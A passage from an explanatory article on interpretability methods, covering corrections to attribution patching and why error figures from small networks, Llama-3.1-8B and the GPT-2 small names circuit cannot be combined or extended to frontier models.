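They later proposed another remedy with Zheng in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). An experimenter patches a small sample of components exactly and uses the typical error in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the others. Each component's error tends to recur across prompts from the same task, so exact measurements on a few prompts can improve the estimates on later ones.

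All these corrections aim to reproduce exact patching, including its mistakes. A perfect approximation to exact noising would still rank L9H9 too low.

### From small networks to frontier models

The figures in these studies can't be combined into a general error rate because they measure different things. The 0.81 on MIB's known circuit comes from comparing a ranking with connections that researchers built into one small network. The 46.2% in Llama-3.1-8B comes from comparing a shortcut with exact patching, in a model whose true mechanism nobody knows. Scores from resampled data measure how consistent a method's results are across samples.

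None of these studies measures how often a method finds the right component in a frontier model. Zhang and Wang's largest model has 9 billion parameters, and the networks with known circuits are much smaller. Running the same tests on a larger model would measure speed, stability and agreement with exact patching, but not whether the method found the right components.

The names circuit in GPT-2 small is the closest thing to a known mechanism in a naturally trained language model, but it is incomplete, and Wang and colleagues found it partly through ablation and patching. If another method identifies different components, that method could be wrong, or it could have found something they missed.
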